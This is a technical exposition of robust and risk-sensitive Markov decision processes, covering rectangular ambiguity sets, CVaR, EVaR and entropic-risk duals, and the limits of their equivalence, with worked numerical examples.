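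Keeping the links makes the general problem intractable. Even for a fixed policy, it is NP-hard to decide whether the worst-case mean falls below a given number. Grand-Clément gives a proof by reduction from the problem of deciding whether a road map has a round trip that visits every town exactly once. The agent has no choices to make and earns 1 whenever it is in its home town. Nature sets the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities of the roads into each town must add up to 1, as must those of the roads out of it. This condition links the states and limits the average time between visits home to at most the number of towns.

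Nature minimizes the agent's return by making the visits as rare and as evenly spaced as possible. Spacing matters because, with discounting, irregular gaps with the same average are worth more to the agent. Nature can achieve both only by sending the agent on a round trip through every town. With five towns and γ = 0.9, the worst-case return is 1/(1 − 0.9⁵), or about 2.44, if such a trip exists, and higher if it doesn't. A method that could compute the worst-case return of every policy would therefore also solve the road-map problem.

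Some linked sets are easier than this, but the robust Bellman equation does not work in general for any of them. Grand-Clément proves that if the equation gives the right value for all rewards, discount factors and starting distributions, the set must be rectangular once all mixtures of its members are included.

Including the mixtures can itself lower the best guaranteed return, because it can remove the agent's chance to learn. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent faces the same two actions at every second step. One leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, but the agent doesn't know which is which. With γ = 0.9, choosing at random every time gives a mean return of about 2.37. An agent that remembers its first result and then keeps to the good action gets about 4.29. If the set also contains the mixtures, nature can pick a model in which both actions lead to the reward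 half the time. The agent then has nothing to learn, so the optimal policy needs no memory, but the best guarantee falls back to 2.37.

### Limiting how often nature deviates

Rectangular sets are also pessimistic because the worst case can recur at every step. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (Zhang, Hu and Li, 2023) lets an adversary pick a new model at each step and proves that the adversary does just as well by repeating the same worst choice for each state and action.

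Suppose an agent has one job at each of twenty sites. The nominal failure probability is 0.05 everywhere, but each site independently has a 1 in 10 chance that its true probability is 0.10. A rectangular planner assumes 0.10 at all twenty sites, although the chance of this is only 1 in 10²⁰. It therefore values the fast method at 140 in total and chooses the slow method, which gives 160.

Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, deal with this by limiting the number of states in which nature can depart from the nominal model. If states deviate independently and m of them do so on average, then with probability at least 1 − δ the number that deviate is no more than

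D = m + (L/3) × (1 + √(1 + 18m/L)), where L = log(1/δ).

With m = 2 and δ = 0.05, this gives 6.6, so the planner has to prepare for six bad sites. Using the fast method everywhere then has a worst-case total of 14 × 8.5 + 6 × 7 = 161, and the agent chooses it. The formula is somewhat loose, since an exact binomial calculation gives a limit of four.

The twenty sites are easy to plan for because they are all alike and the agent visits each once. Mannor and colleagues proved that planning with a limit on the number of deviating states is NP-hard in general, even when each state's uncertainty set is a line segment between two points. The problem is tractable if only the rewards are uncertain.

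It also becomes tractable if the limit is on the number of steps at which nature deviates, and the agent can see after each step whether nature deviated. The planner then adds nature's remaining budget d to the state. For each action, it takes the lower of the nominal mean with d deviations left and the worst mean with d − 1 left.

Suppose the agent has four jobs left and nature can raise the failure probability to 0.10 in one of them. If the agent uses the fast method and nature deviates at once, the agent gets 7 now and 3 × 8.5 from the other jobs, for a total of 32.5. If nature waits, the agent gets 8.5 now, and the three remaining jobs, with the deviation still to come, are worth 24, so the total is again 32.5. Both totals are higher than the 32 from the slow method. With two jobs left and the deviation unused, the agent switches to the slow method because too few jobs remain to make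 up for a loss of 1.5.

Mannor and colleagues tested this version on a simulated shop that usually has about 10 customers a day but occasionally gets a rush of 20. Over 100 days, with a budget close to the expected number of rushes, the policy earned about as much as one that knew how likely a rush was. Policies that ignored rushes or prepared for one every day did worse.

The method works only if the agent can recognise a deviation. An agent could realistically recognise a storm or a market crash, two of the examples given for the method, but one failed job would hardly show whether the failure probability had been 0.05 or 0.10. *Robust MDPs with k-rectangular uncertainty* (2016) extends the approach to a wider class of linked sets, which planners can also handle by adding information to the state.

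### Common ambiguity sets

Most researchers use rectangular sets and choose a rule for how far each next-state distribution p may be from the nominal p₀. The table applies five common rules to the three-outcome example, where the nominal mean is 8.2.

| Set | Condition on p | Worst probabilities of success, delay and failure | Worst mean | Work for each state and action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability intervals | \|p(s′) − p₀(s′)\| ≤ 0.03 for each s′ | 0.87, 0.05, 0.08 | 7.3 | Sort the outcomes by value |
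| Total variation | ½ Σ \|p(s′) − p₀(s′)\| ≤ 0.05 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.10 | 6.7 | Sort the outcomes by value |
| Kullback-Leibler (KL) | Σ p(s′) log(p(s′)/p₀(s′)) ≤ 0.02 | 0.847, 0.055, 0.098 | 6.7 | Search over one number |
| Wasserstein | Cost of moving probability from p₀ to p ≤ 0.05 | 0.90, 0, 0.10 | 7.0 | Linear program, or a search over one number |
| Contamination | p = 0.95 p₀ + 0.05 q, for any q | 0.855, 0.0475, 0.0975 | 6.8 | Find the lowest value |

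The limits apply to different quantities, so the means don't show which rule is the most cautious. The rules differ more in which changes to the transition probabilities they allow. Intervals limit each probability separately, which is convenient when some transitions have much more data than others. Total variation limits how much probability can move in total, and in the worst case it moves from the best outcome to the worst.

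Under a KL limit, nature multiplies each nominal probability by a factor that grows as the outcome's value falls. It therefore can't give any probability to an outcome that the nominal model excludes, which the other four rules can allow. The worst mean with a limit of ε is

max over τ > 0 of { −τ log E₀[exp(−V(s′)/τ)] − τε },

where E₀ is the mean under the nominal model. The best τ in the example is about 41.

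A Wasserstein set requires a distance between states, and moving probability costs the amount moved times the distance. In the table, a delay is one unit from both success and failure, and success is two units from failure. Turning a delay into a failure lowers the value by 24 for one unit of distance, while turning a success into a failure lowers it by 30 for two. Nature therefore spends its whole budget on turning delays into failures. This suits problems in which the likeliest errors are small displacements, such as a robot ending up slightly to the left of where the model predicts. Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity*, use a dual formula that replaces the search over distributions with a search over a single price λ. When cost is proportional to distance, the worst mean is

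max over λ ≥ 0 of { E₀[ min over y of (V(y) + λ × distance(s′, y)) ] − λε }.

The worst case is simplest to compute for contamination sets. With probability ρ, the model can send the agent to any state, so the worst-case expected value is (1 − ρ) E₀[V(s′)] + ρ min V. The minimum is over all states, so one terrible state lowers the value of every action, even those that could never lead there under the nominal model.

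The time for these calculations adds up because the planner repeats them for every state and action. Petrik timed one update of an inventory problem with 200 states and actions. The ordinary update took 0.04 seconds. With a limit on the sum of absolute differences (twice the total variation), a general linear-programming solver took 1.1 minutes for an (s,a)-rectangular set and 16.7 minutes for an s-rectangular one. Specialised algorithms reduced these times to 0.6 and 0.7 seconds, still at least fifteen times as long as the ordinary update.

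Linear programming solves an ordinary MDP exactly in polynomial time, as *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) notes. In *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026) proved that (s,a)-rectangular problems whose uncertainty sets have finitely many corners are equivalent to turn-based two-player games. Solving these robust problems exactly is at least as hard as solving simple stochastic games, which have no known polynomial-time algorithm. This matters less in practice, because repeated updates soon come close to the exact values unless γ is very near 1.

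### Building a set from data

The size of the set usually comes from a confidence region. Suppose the agent has tried an action n times in a state with k possible next states. With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed frequencies are within a total variation distance of

√( log((2^k − 2)/δ) / (2n) )

of the true probabilities. With three outcomes and δ = 0.05, this radius is about 0.155 after 100 trials, 0.049 after 1,000 and 0.015 after 10,000. If the observed frequencies stay at 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the fast method's worst mean rises from 3.6 to 6.7 and then to 7.7. It passes 8, and the agent switches to the fast method, after about 54,000 trials. Quadrupling the data halves the radius, so a small advantage like the 0.2 here takes a long time to establish.

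If the region contains the true model with probability 1 − δ, it also guarantees, with at least that probability, that the agent's true mean return is no lower than the worst-case value. This is because the worst case over a set that includes the true model can't be better than the truth. Wiesemann and colleagues derived such regions from a recorded history of states and actions. The guarantee requires the region to hold for all state-action pairs at once, so each pair gets only a share of δ. Each pair therefore needs more trials for the same radius, but the number grows slowly, to roughly three times as many with 40,000 pairs.

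The guarantee is often conservative. The true model can lie outside the region in some state that hardly matters, and the policy will still do better than its bound. The formula also assumes that the trials come from the environment where the agent will act. If conditions may change later, someone must choose the radius by judgement. In *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal, 2025), too small a radius gives little protection, while too large a one makes the agent overly cautious and can slow or destabilise its learning.

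### Two meanings of "distributionally robust"

The term "distributionally robust MDP" has changed its meaning. Xu and Mannor, in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2012), treated the environment's model as a random draw from an unknown distribution μ. The agent knows some facts about μ and maximises its mean return under the worst μ that fits them:

max over policies of min over μ of E_(P drawn from μ)[ E_P[R] ].

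Suppose the agent knows that the failure probability is at most 0.10, and that it is at most 0.06 with probability at least 0.9. The worst μ puts 0.9 of its weight on 0.06 and the rest on 0.10, so the average failure probability is 0.064. The two-outcome fast method then has a mean of 8.08, and the agent chooses it. A plain robust agent would use only the limit of 0.10, get a mean of 7 and choose the slow method. Xu and Mannor's agent is less pessimistic because it accounts for how unlikely the worst models are.

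Recent papers mostly use "distributionally robust MDP" in a simpler sense. Satheesh and colleagues and Hafsi and colleagues use it to mean a robust MDP whose set contains every transition distribution within some distance of the nominal one. These distributions are over next states rather than over models, and the definition doesn't specify which models in the set are more likely. An agent of this kind is as pessimistic as any other robust agent with the same set.

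### Learning robust policies from samples

A robust agent is harder to train than an ordinary one because the worst case depends on the whole next-state distribution, and the agent sees only one next state at a time. With a single sample, the KL expression −τ log(exp(−V/τ)) − τε reduces to V − τε. If the agent averages these estimates and then optimizes τ, τ goes to zero and the result is the ordinary mean of 8.2 instead of the robust value of 6.7.

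Contamination sets avoid the problem because (1 − ρ) V(s′) + ρ min V, computed from a single sampled next state s′, is correct on average. Hafsi and colleagues credit Wang and Zou with using this structure to train policies by gradient methods. Zhang and colleagues instead used a "soft" robust MDP, in which nature can pick any model but incurs a KL penalty for moving away from the nominal one. The penalty's weight fixes τ in advance, so the agent can learn the average inside the logarithm from recorded data and take the logarithm afterwards. Their method works with nonlinear function approximators, such as neural networks, and they bounded the amount of data it needs.

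Satheesh and colleagues keep the hard KL limit and train a second network to predict the best τ for each state and action. An error in τ is fairly harmless, because the correct τ maximises the expression and any other gives a score that is too low. In the example, τ = 20 gives 6.1 instead of 6.7. An error in the estimated average can make the score too high or too low.

They also worked out how much the worst-case value falls as robustness increases. For a single step, the worst mean falls by about τ times any small increase in the limit ε, so raising ε from 0.020 to 0.021 in the example lowers it by about 0.04. Over a whole run, the rate is γ/(1 − γ) times the average τ in the situations the agent meets under the worst-case model. Their algorithm starts with a small set and widens it during training, more slowly when this rate is high. It only approximates the formula, because it collects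 its data under the nominal model and so averages τ over the situations the agent meets there.

Policy gradients add a further complication because changing the policy can change which model is worst. If the agent chooses between the two variants of the fast method by tossing a fair coin, every split of the 0.10 is equally bad. But if it assumes one split and follows the gradient, it shifts towards the variant that is safer under that split, which makes its result worse under the opposite one.

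Hafsi and colleagues studied the same problem for (s,a)-rectangular Wasserstein sets. If one model is strictly the worst, the agent can hold it fixed and use the ordinary policy gradient. If several tie, the benefit of a small policy change is the smallest benefit it brings under any of the tied models. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they turned this rule into an algorithm that never lowers the guaranteed value and approaches policies that no small change can improve, though these may not be optimal. Their version for neural networks needs stronger assumptions, including that the worst-case model is unique.

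## Proofs that the two kinds of objective coincide

The CVaR agent's score of −5 for the fast method equals the plain mean of a method that fails half the time, and this is one case of a general rule. If p is the nominal distribution of outcomes and q is an altered one, then

CVaR_alpha(R) = min over q of E_q[R], where q(x) ≤ p(x)/alpha for every outcome x.

The density ratio q(x)/p(x) is how many times more likely outcome x is under the altered model q than under the nominal model p. For a single decision, an agent that maximizes the average of its worst alpha fraction of returns makes the same choices as a robust agent that maximizes its worst-case expected return over all models with density ratios of at most 1/alpha. Mathematicians call the formula for this equivalence a dual representation.

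### CVaR as a worst case

The two objectives agree for the fast method at alpha = 0.5. In a typical hundred runs, the worst fifty are five failures and forty-five successes, with an average of (5 × (−20) + 45 × 10)/50 = 7. For the robust agent, a density ratio of at most 2 lets the failure probability double to 0.10, which also gives a mean of 7.

This always works because nature, under such a limit, lowers the mean most by multiplying the probability of the worst outcome by 1/alpha, then that of the next worst, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. An outcome at the boundary, such as success in the example, gets whatever probability remains, and all better outcomes get none. The outcomes are used up to a total nominal probability of alpha, so the resulting mean is the average over the worst alpha fraction of returns.

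One agent breaks even on the fast method at an alpha of 0.75, and the other at a failure probability of one in fifteen. These are therefore the same point, since 0.05/0.75 is one in fifteen.

The dual also explains the threshold z in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. Write ξ for the density ratio. It must average 1 under the nominal model, and z acts as a price for breaking this rule. With the price included, nature minimises

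E[ξR] + z(1 − E[ξ]) = z − E[ξ(z − R)].

The minimising ξ is therefore 1/alpha when the return R is below z and zero when R is above z. Substituting it gives z − (1/alpha) E[(z − R)⁺], and maximising over z enforces the constraint E[ξ] = 1.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, describe 1/alpha as a budget for changing the model. At alpha = 1 the budget is 1, so nature cannot change the model and the agent is risk-neutral. They also note that nature can only multiply probabilities, so an outcome with a nominal probability of zero stays at zero.

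### Exponential utility as a penalised worst case

Exponential utility has a dual without a fixed limit. Nature can choose any q that the nominal model's support allows, but it pays for moving away from p:

ERM_beta(R) = min over q of { E_q[R] + (1/beta) × KL(q‖p) },

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A larger beta makes deviations cheaper, so the agent is more cautious.

At beta = 0.05, nature raises the fast method's failure probability from 0.05 to about 0.19. The mean falls to 4.27 and the penalty is 2.52, for a total of 6.79, which equals the entropic risk. Any other failure probability gives a higher total. At 0.10, the mean would be 7 and the penalty 0.41, for a total of 7.41. At 0.50, the mean would be −5, but the penalty of 16.6 would bring the total to 11.6.

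The proof takes one line of algebra. Let q* be the distribution proportional to p(x) exp(−beta × R(x)), which tilts the nominal model towards low returns. Then for every q,

E_q[R] + (1/beta) KL(q‖p) = ERM_beta(R) + (1/beta) KL(q‖q*).

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The minimum is therefore at q = q*, where the total equals the entropic risk.

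The dual shows why the entropic agent's choices depend on the units of reward. If every reward is multiplied by five, nature gains five times as much from each failure, but the penalty stays the same. At beta = 0.01, nature raises the failure probability to 0.066 with the original rewards and to 0.19 with the scaled ones.

EVaR puts a hard limit on the same divergence. With τ = 1/beta and ε = −log(alpha), the formula for the worst mean over a KL ambiguity set becomes the definition of EVaR at level alpha. At alpha = 0.1, the limit is about 2.3, and the failure probability can rise to 0.89, compared with 0.50 under CVaR. A model whose density ratios are all at most 1/alpha has a divergence of at most log(1/alpha), so EVaR's set contains CVaR's, and EVaR is therefore never higher than CVaR.

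### Which risk measures have a dual

A classical theorem that Zhang and colleagues build on says which risk measures have such a form. In terms of rewards, it covers every measure with three properties:

- A return that is at least as high in every outcome never gets a lower score.
- Adding a sure amount to the return adds the same amount to the score.
- The average of two returns scores at least as high as the average of their scores, so spreading one's bets never hurts.

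These are the convex risk measures. With finitely many outcomes, each equals the minimum over q of E_q[R] + D(q), for some penalty D. The third property makes the score a concave function of the returns, so it is the lower envelope of a family of planes. Each plane's slopes are weights on the outcomes. The first property keeps these weights from being negative and the second makes them add up to 1, so they are probabilities.

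A convex risk measure is coherent if doubling the return also doubles the score. Its penalty is then zero for distributions in an ambiguity set and infinite for all others. CVaR and EVaR are coherent, while entropic risk is only convex.

The variance penalty fails the first property because its slopes can be negative. For the even chance of 0 or 10 that the agent with lambda = 0.3 turned down, the slopes are 2 for the outcome 0 and −1 for the outcome 10. They add up to 1, but they can't be nature's probabilities because the one for the good outcome is negative. A slope is negative exactly when its outcome exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2 × lambda), the limit in Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz's condition.

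### Iterated risk and rectangular sets

For an agent that acts over many steps, the result depends on where it applies the risk measure. With iterated CVaR, the one-step dual goes straight into the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of min over p of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′) V(s′) ], where p(s′) ≤ p₀(s′|s,a)/alpha.

This is the robust Bellman equation for an (s,a)-rectangular set, so both objectives give the same values and best actions. In *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, Osogami proved the equivalence for runs of fixed length without discounting. He counts two objectives as equivalent only if they have the same optimal action in each state, whatever the numbers in the problem.

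The robust reading makes iterated scores easier to interpret. In the traffic example, the iterated CVaR of −21 is the plain mean when busy traffic is twice as common and every busy journey falls in the slower half. The slowest journeys are then four times as likely as under the nominal model, because nature can double a probability at each of the two stages. Under the static measure, nature can at most double the probability of a whole journey.

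Osogami extended the result to random rewards, where the agent must apply CVaR to each reward as well as to the value of what follows. Suppose a failure gives a reward of −10 or −30 with equal probability. At alpha = 0.5, nature doubles the failure probability to 0.10 and makes every failure give −30, so the fast method is worth 0.90 × 10 + 0.10 × (−30) = 6.

He also considered CVaR's single setting too inflexible. With a small alpha, the worst-case distribution gives the good outcomes no probability, while a larger alpha may not let the probabilities of the bad outcomes rise enough. His remedy is a weighted average of CVaRs at several levels. This corresponds to a set of distributions in which outcomes with a total nominal probability of t have a total probability of at most g(t), for some concave function g.

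In the three-outcome version of the fast method, CVaR at alpha = 0.1 excludes success from the average and gives −8. An equal mix of this CVaR and the ordinary mean gives 0.1. In the corresponding worst case, the probabilities of delay and failure rise from 0.05 to 0.275 each, and the probability of success falls to 0.45.

For exponential utility, Osogami proved that the matching robust MDP adds a KL penalty at every step. The paper prints the coefficient as beta, but it should be 1/beta. Applying the measure once gives the same result as applying it at every step, because of the tower property. Similarly, the KL divergence between two distributions over whole runs is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. An agent at beta = 0.05 that does two independent jobs by the fast method gets 2 × 6.79 = 13.58 either way, and nature raises the failure probability to 0.19 in both cases.

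This result also gives a practical way to solve a robust MDP that looks hard, one in which nature can pick almost any model subject to a penalty. The equivalent risk-sensitive problem needs only ordinary dynamic programming with a logarithm and an exponential at each step.

### Static CVaR and a budget for the whole run

Static CVaR needs a different kind of adversary. The return of a whole run is a single random quantity, so the one-step dual applies to it directly, and nature can make any complete run up to 1/alpha times as likely. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, expressed this limit in terms of individual transitions. If nature multiplies the probability of the transition at step t by a factor δ_t, the factors along every run must satisfy

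δ_1 × δ_2 × … × δ_T ≤ 1/alpha.

The static CVaR is the worst mean return under this constraint. The constraint covers the whole run, so the more nature changes early, the less it can change later. Chow and colleagues compare the constraint with the limited number of deviations that Mannor and colleagues studied. Taking logarithms turns the product in the constraint into a sum, so it limits the total size of the changes rather than their number.

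If an agent uses the fast method for two independent jobs, both jobs fail with probability 0.0025, for a return of −40, and exactly one fails with probability 0.095, for a return of −10. At alpha = 0.05, the worst 5 percent of runs therefore average (0.0025 × (−40) + 0.0475 × (−10))/0.05 = −11.5. Nature can produce the same average by applying its whole factor of 1/alpha = 20 to the first job's failure probability, so that job fails for certain and returns −20. This leaves no budget for the second job, which keeps its nominal mean of 8.5.

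With iterated CVaR, nature can multiply probabilities by up to 20 for each job separately. Both jobs then fail for certain, which gives a score of −40 and makes a double failure 400 times as likely. Chow and colleagues consider iterated risk very conservative for this reason. The table compares these scores with those of the other measures.

| Objective for the two jobs | What nature can do | Score |
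|---|---|---|
| Entropic risk, beta = 0.05 | Change the model at a price of 20 per unit of KL divergence | 13.6 |
| Static CVaR, alpha = 0.05 | Make each complete run up to 20 times as likely | −11.5 |
| Static EVaR, alpha = 0.05 | Use a total KL divergence of up to log 20 | −21.9 |
| Iterated CVaR, alpha = 0.05 | Make each outcome of each job up to 20 times as likely | −40 |

### Why nature needs a memory

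Chow and colleagues' proposition lets each factor depend only on the current state and the next one, but their proof uses arbitrary reweightings of whole runs. In general, nature can produce such a reweighting step by step only if its factors may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the proposition needs that qualification.

If the agent returns to the same state after the first of these two jobs, the adversary needs memory to reach the static CVaR, which is −10 at alpha = 0.1. It first raises the failure probability of the first job to 0.5, a factor of 10. If that job fails, the budget is used up and the second job keeps its failure probability of 0.05. If it succeeds, the adversary raises the failure probability of the second job to 0.95. An adversary without memory would have to give the second job the same failure probability whether the first failed or succeeded, and the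 lowest mean it could reach within the budget is 3.5. The equivalence therefore holds for an adversary that remembers the run, or in an MDP whose states record enough of it.

If the policy is fixed, nature can track its remaining budget, expressed as a CVaR level, instead of the full history. The level starts at alpha. When nature multiplies the probability of the next state by ξ, the level is also multiplied by ξ, and it can never rise above 1. The CVaR at the current level is the lowest weighted average nature can produce from the next states' CVaRs, each taken at its new level.

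In the accident example with alpha = 0.1, nature multiplies the accident's probability of 0.08 by 10, so it becomes 0.8 and the level after an accident becomes 1. At level 1, nature can't change the probabilities any further, so the plain mean applies, which is −30 + 8.5 = −21.5 with the fast method. The other 0.2 of the probability goes to runs without an accident, where the slow method gives 8. The static CVaR of the best plan is therefore 0.8 × (−21.5) + 0.2 × 8 = −15.6.

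The level always lies between 0 and 1, while the accumulated reward that Bäuerle and Ott add to the state has no such bounds. Godbout and Durand say this is why many researchers preferred to plan with the level. Chow and colleagues built a planning algorithm that uses the level, but it can return a suboptimal policy.

### A budget shared between chance and ignorance

An agent may also have several candidate models with a probability for each, instead of a single nominal one. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the CVaR of its return is again a worst-case mean. Nature can now change both the probabilities of the models and the transitions within each model. The factor for the model times the factors along the run can be at most 1/alpha. (Here too, the factors must in general be able to depend on the history.)

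Suppose the good model has probability 0.9 and the bad one 0.1, and the fast method fails with probability 0.04 under the good model and 0.14 under the bad one. The overall failure probability is still 0.05, so the CVaR of one job at alpha = 0.5 is still 7. Nature can produce this value by doubling the probability of the bad model to 0.2, which uses up the budget under that model, and raising the failure probability under the good model from 0.04 to 0.09. The overall failure probability is then 0.2 × 0.14 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.10.

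It doesn't matter for one job how the failure probability of 0.05 divides into chance and ignorance, but it matters a great deal over 1,000 jobs, because only chance averages out. At alpha = 0.1, nature's most damaging choice is to make the bad model certain. Always using the fast method then brings in about 5,800 in the worst tenth of cases, compared with about 8,100 when the agent knew that the failure probability was 0.05. This is well below the slow method's 8,000. Static CVaR with a distribution over models therefore protects against a wrong estimate even over a long series of jobs, where it gives little protection against chance.

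### General results for iterated measures

Osogami's theorems cover particular measures and runs of fixed length. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) proves a version for coherent measures in general, with finite or infinite runs. This version allows infinitely many states and unbounded rewards, subject to technical conditions on how fast the rewards can grow and on the continuity of the measure.

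In Bäuerle and Glauner's model, a random disturbance determines the next state, as the weather might determine next season's pest population. At each step, nature sees the state and the action, then picks the disturbance's distribution from a fixed set. The iterated score is defined one step at a time, but the theorem shows that it also equals the lowest mean total discounted reward over a set of complete models. Bäuerle and Glauner call this a global interpretation of the objective.

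In *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures*, Bäuerle and Glauner (2020) start from the robust problem and identify ambiguity sets for which solving it amounts to optimising a coherent risk measure. They also prove that neither the agent nor nature needs to randomise. Players in a classical zero-sum game such as rock-paper-scissors have to randomise because they move simultaneously, but here nature moves after seeing the agent's action, so the agent gains nothing by being unpredictable.

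Zhang and colleagues went beyond coherent measures to all convex ones. Their soft robust MDP charges nature a penalty D at every step, and they proved that its values and optimal actions are the same as those of an agent with

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ φ(V(s′)) ],

where φ is the convex risk measure whose dual has the penalty D. If D is zero inside an ambiguity set and infinite outside it, this is an ordinary robust MDP. The theorem thus covers hard limits and prices at once, for discounted runs that never end.

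In the entropic case, their penalty is discounted at the same rate as the rewards, so it matches an agent that uses the same beta at every step. This objective differs from the exponential utility of the discounted return, where the effective beta falls over time. For a run of finite length, the dual of the exponential utility objective combines discounted rewards with an undiscounted penalty. The penalty for changing the model is as large late in the run as early on, but there is less reward left to lose, so nature changes the model less and the agent can be bolder. Zhang and colleagues consider it unclear whether exponential utility has a similar robust interpretation when a discounted run never ends.

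### Policies that toss a coin

The measure of Zhang and colleagues also differs from Ruszczyński's Markov risk measure, the classical version of iterated risk, when a policy is random. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin to choose between the slow and the fast method, and applies CVaR at alpha = 0.1. Zhang and colleagues compute the CVaR of each action separately and take the ordinary average, which gives 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (−5) = 1.5. The Markov risk measure first combines the coin and the environment into a single distribution, with a 0.5 chance of 8, a 0.475 chance of 10 and a 0.025 chance of −20. The CVaR is then the average of the worst tenth of this distribution, which is 1.

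In robust terms, the classical measure lets nature tamper with the agent's coin. Its worst case has a 0.75 chance of 8 and a 0.25 chance of −20, so the coin lands on the fast method only when that method is about to fail. The set of models available to nature then depends on the agent's policy, unlike in a standard robust MDP. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the coin stays fair and nature can change only the environment.

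The two objectives agree for policies that don't randomise. They also have the same optimal value whenever randomising can't improve the classical score, which is the case for CVaR. For example, tossing the coin scores 1, while always using the slow method scores 8. The two objectives can differ for some other risk measures, such as the mean minus a penalty for falling below it, and for training methods that reward the policy for staying random.

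The choice of measure also affects training. Zhang and colleagues proved that with finitely many states and actions, exact gradient ascent on their objective reaches an optimal policy if every policy has some chance of visiting every state. The number of updates grows as 1/ε² for an error of ε. Earlier work had shown that the Markov risk measure may lack the property this proof relies on, so gradient ascent on it may stop at a policy that isn't optimal. The guarantee requires the exact gradient, which is an average over runs in the worst-case model and is hard to estimate for an agent that can only collect runs from the nominal environment.

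### CVaR inside an ambiguity set

An agent that is cautious in both ways seeks the policy with the highest CVaR under the worst model in a set. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Ni and Lai (2024) use the dual to combine the two kinds of caution. If the ambiguity set allows density ratios of up to K, and CVaR allows a further factor of 1/alpha, the combined limit is K/alpha. The robust CVaR at level alpha is then the ordinary CVaR at level alpha/K under the nominal model.

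The equivalence is exact for a single step. At alpha = 0.5 and K = 2, the failure probability of the fast method can double to 0.10, and the worst half of runs then averages 4, the same as the nominal CVaR at level 0.25. An agent with a CVaR planner could therefore handle both kinds of caution by lowering alpha, without a new algorithm.

Over several steps, the formula can overestimate the robust value. Ni and Lai use a rectangular set, which gives nature a factor of K at every step, but the formula counts that factor only once. Suppose the agent does two jobs with the fast method, with alpha = 0.05 and K = 2. If nature raises each job's failure probability to 0.10, the worst 5 percent of runs average −16, but the formula gives the nominal CVaR at level 0.025, which is −13. Dividing alpha by K once for each step always gives a lower bound, and in this example it gives exactly −16. For long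 runs, the resulting level is so small that the bound is close to the worst possible return.

Ni and Lai also conclude that, under a KL limit of log κ, the robust CVaR equals the EVaR at level alpha/κ^(1/alpha), but this does not hold in general. With no ambiguity, κ is 1 and the robust CVaR should equal the ordinary CVaR, which is −5 for the fast method at alpha = 0.1. The formula instead gives the EVaR, which is −16.6.

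The formula can also be too optimistic. A KL limit of about 0.001 is just enough to allow a failure probability of 0.06. At alpha = 0.06, the worst 6% of runs are then all failures, so the CVaR is −20, but the formula gives −19.4. The error is small here, but it means the EVaR is not a guaranteed lower bound.

In Ni and Lai's last case, K depends on the state and the action, as when the agent has much more data on one method than another. No single change to alpha can reproduce this. At alpha = 0.5, a well-tested version of the fast method with K = 1.2 is worth 6.4, while a new version with the same nominal failure probability and K = 2 is worth 4. Ni and Lai define NCVaR, a coherent risk measure that uses these varying limits, and plan for it by tracking the remaining level, as Chow and colleagues do.

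## Proofs of where the equivalence stops

The equivalence theorems build an ambiguity set around a nominal model. An agent with a given risk measure therefore guards against certain errors in its model, but these may not be the likely ones. The set can leave out outcomes the agent hasn't seen, and its relative size doesn't depend on how much data the agent has. For static CVaR, a popular planning algorithm based on its dual can also return the wrong policy.

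### Outcomes that the model rules out

Suppose an agent has tried the fast method twenty times without a failure and uses the observed frequencies as its nominal model, so its estimated failure probability is 0. CVaR can multiply this probability by at most 1/alpha, which leaves it at 0, so the fast method scores 10 at every alpha. It also scores 10 under exponential utility at every beta, because the penalty includes the term q log(q/p), which is infinite when the nominal probability p is 0 and the altered probability q is not. EVaR limits the same divergence, so it gives 10 too. Under all three measures, the agent chooses the fast method however cautious it is.

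If the nominal failure probability is even slightly above 0, a strong enough risk-aversion setting makes the agent refuse the fast method. A CVaR agent refuses it when alpha is below fifteen times that probability, so an alpha of 0.01 is enough when the probability is 0.001. At the same probability, an entropic agent refuses it once beta exceeds about 0.21.

The same limit applies to any risk measure that depends only on the distribution of returns. Under this nominal model, the fast method's return has the same distribution as a guaranteed return of 10, so any such measure must give the two the same score. To score the fast method lower, an agent needs to know that a failure is possible and would return −20, which is not in the distribution.

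Some ambiguity sets use this information. The table compares five sets for an estimated failure probability of 0.

| Set | Highest failure probability | Worst mean |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio of at most 10 (CVaR at alpha = 0.1) | 0 | 10 |
| Any finite limit on KL(altered‖nominal) (EVaR) | 0 | 10 |
| Total variation of at most 0.10 | 0.10 | 7 |
| Wasserstein cost of at most 0.10, with failure two units from success | 0.05 | 8.5 |
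| 95 percent upper limit from twenty trials without a failure | 0.14 | 5.8 |

The last row uses the fact that twenty successes in a row have probability 0.05 if the true failure probability is about 0.14. An agent with this set refuses the fast method until it has seen 44 trials without a failure. The Wasserstein agent in the table still takes the fast method, because its limit is too small for the added failures to change its choice.

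The order of the two distributions in a KL limit also matters. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, reverse the order used in the entropic dual. Their set contains every distribution under which the observed data are at least c times as likely as under the best estimate. For n observations, this means

KL(estimate‖candidate) ≤ log(1/c)/n.

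An outcome with an estimated probability of 0 adds nothing to this divergence, so a candidate can give it a positive probability. If the candidate's failure probability is 0.10, the divergence is about 0.105 in this order and infinite in the reverse order. With c = 0.05 and twenty trials without a failure, the highest failure probability is again 0.14.

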